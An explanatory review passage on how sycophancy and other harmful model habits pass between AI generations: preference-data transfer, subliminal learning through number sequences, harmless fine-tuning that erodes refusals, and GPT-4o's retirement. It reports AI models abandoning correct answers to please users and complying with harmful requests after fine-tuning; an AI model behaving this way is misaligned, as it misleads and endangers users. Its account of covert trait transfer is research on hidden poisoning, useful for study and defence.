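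*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that there is also a slower loop, in which people adopt a model's biases and then pass them on through the text and feedback used to train the next model. For instance, people who get used to flattering replies might start to rate frank ones more harshly. The paper doesn't measure the whole loop.

### Examples written by an earlier model

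When an older model writes the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the new model imitates the habits visible in those examples. The closest evidence on emotional harm comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning three small models on ordinary ChatGPT replies made them worse at answering mental-health questions.

A model can also pick up another model's habit from replies that don't display it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines the preference data for OLMo 3. In almost half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, though training on such pairs appears to teach only better writing.

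Preference tuning on the full dataset raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers from 12% to 32%. Tuning only on the pairs from the two Qwen models raised it to 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs reduced it to 0.6%.

The DPO formula suggests why. If model $C$ writes every preferred reply and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is

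$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

This is positive for any reply that $C$ is more likely to give than $R$. Tuning therefore reinforces whatever distinguishes $C$ from $R$, apparently even in situations that the data never cover. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and the researchers found none among these in which a model gave way to a mistaken user. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, so deleting bad examples, the usual remedy, may not work here.

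Across 15 pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so some of this relationship may reflect differences in size or quality. The transfer also depends on the training method, as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase. Tülu 3's preference data came from a pool of many models, and its sycophancy fell slightly after preference tuning. When the researchers replaced those replies with ones from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled.

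OLMo 3's increase was about 1.2 in log-odds, so a rise of 1 is realistic for a single round and this type of sycophancy. Four such rounds in a row remain hypothetical. A developer would need to test separately whether coldness or possessiveness passes between models in this way.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the cat prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats much more often than before.

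Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student having started with the same parameters. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher differ from the student by a small change in parameters, $d$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how a change in parameters affects the numbers a model produces. The two models' outputs then differ by about $Jd$. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J d$. The part of that step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

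$$d^\top J^\top J d = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So training on the teacher's numbers can't initially move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, so the student also picks up some of the teacher's preference for cats. The argument doesn't apply if the student started with different parameters from the teacher.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student model learns a direction in its activations, much like a persona vector, that reproduces the teacher's bias.

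Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all of a small model's parameters. Transfer also occurred between models with different starting parameters, but it was much weaker. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and training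 data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they do in ordinary chat data.

Harmful habits are most likely to carry over when a model writes training data for a successor built on the same base model. Pretraining a new base model from scratch should remove most of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

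Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tried to pass sycophancy between copies of GPT-2 through number sequences. After training on 250 sequences from a sycophantic teacher, the student gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time. That would make it about as sycophantic as its teacher, which is surprising after so little training on numbers. A small model that measures text similarity judged the answers, so the result needs checking with a better judge and a larger model. A habit of discouraging people from seeing their friends is more complex than a preference for wolves, and its subliminal transfer is so far only a possibility.

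### Later fine-tuning that weakens earlier training

A developer may train a model carefully to handle distress, only for someone else to fine-tune it for another purpose. The new loss usually has no term for keeping the old behaviour. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new examples and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the loss on safe replies. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the second loss by about

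$$-\eta\; g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the gradients point in opposing directions, safe replies become less likely even when every new example is harmless, so the choice of examples matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues, who picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's activations or gradients and found that training on them weakened safety.

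*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless audio data raised compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The highest rate came from examples selected in a similar way. The models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them, so a test of whether a model recognises danger could miss this failure.

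Cheung and Yang studied emotional conversations more directly by fine-tuning models on them. Besides increasing Qwen's compliance with harmful requests, EmpatheticDialogues raised Mistral's from 60% to 88% and SmolLM3's from 37% to 59%. Llama was the exception, but it had complied with 94% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, so its compliance had little room to rise. ESConv, a dataset of emotional-support conversations, raised compliance in Qwen and SmolLM3 but lowered it in Mistral and Llama, so training on emotional support evidently doesn't have to weaken refusals.

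Their test counted an answer as compliant unless it contained one of about 30 refusal phrases, so a confused but harmless answer could count as a failure. More importantly, the prompts were requests for harmful instructions, not messages from upset people. Good evidence shows that later fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but these studies don't measure whether it makes a model colder or more possessive. A direct test would score a model's replies to distressed users before and after fine-tuning it on something unrelated, such as customer service.

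### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

A model's habits can also last because people want to keep the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers after strong complaints, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

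OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT use on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). If 300 million people used ChatGPT in a day, 0.1% would be 300,000 people.

The delay may have harmed people, but nobody has measured how much. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o. These allegations don't show how much harm occurred after the model returned.

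OpenAI said the complaints also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained changes to their personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So users' attachment to one model influenced the design of its successors. But warmth can help people, and OpenAI had reported large improvements on emotional reliance in its October 2025 update. OpenAI didn't say in its retirement announcement whether the new controls affect dependence.

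The complaints also came from a biased sample of users. Someone who had stopped using GPT-4o because it was coming between them and their partner had no reason to ask for it back. OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups at different times, then comparing how lonely people were and how often they saw their friends.
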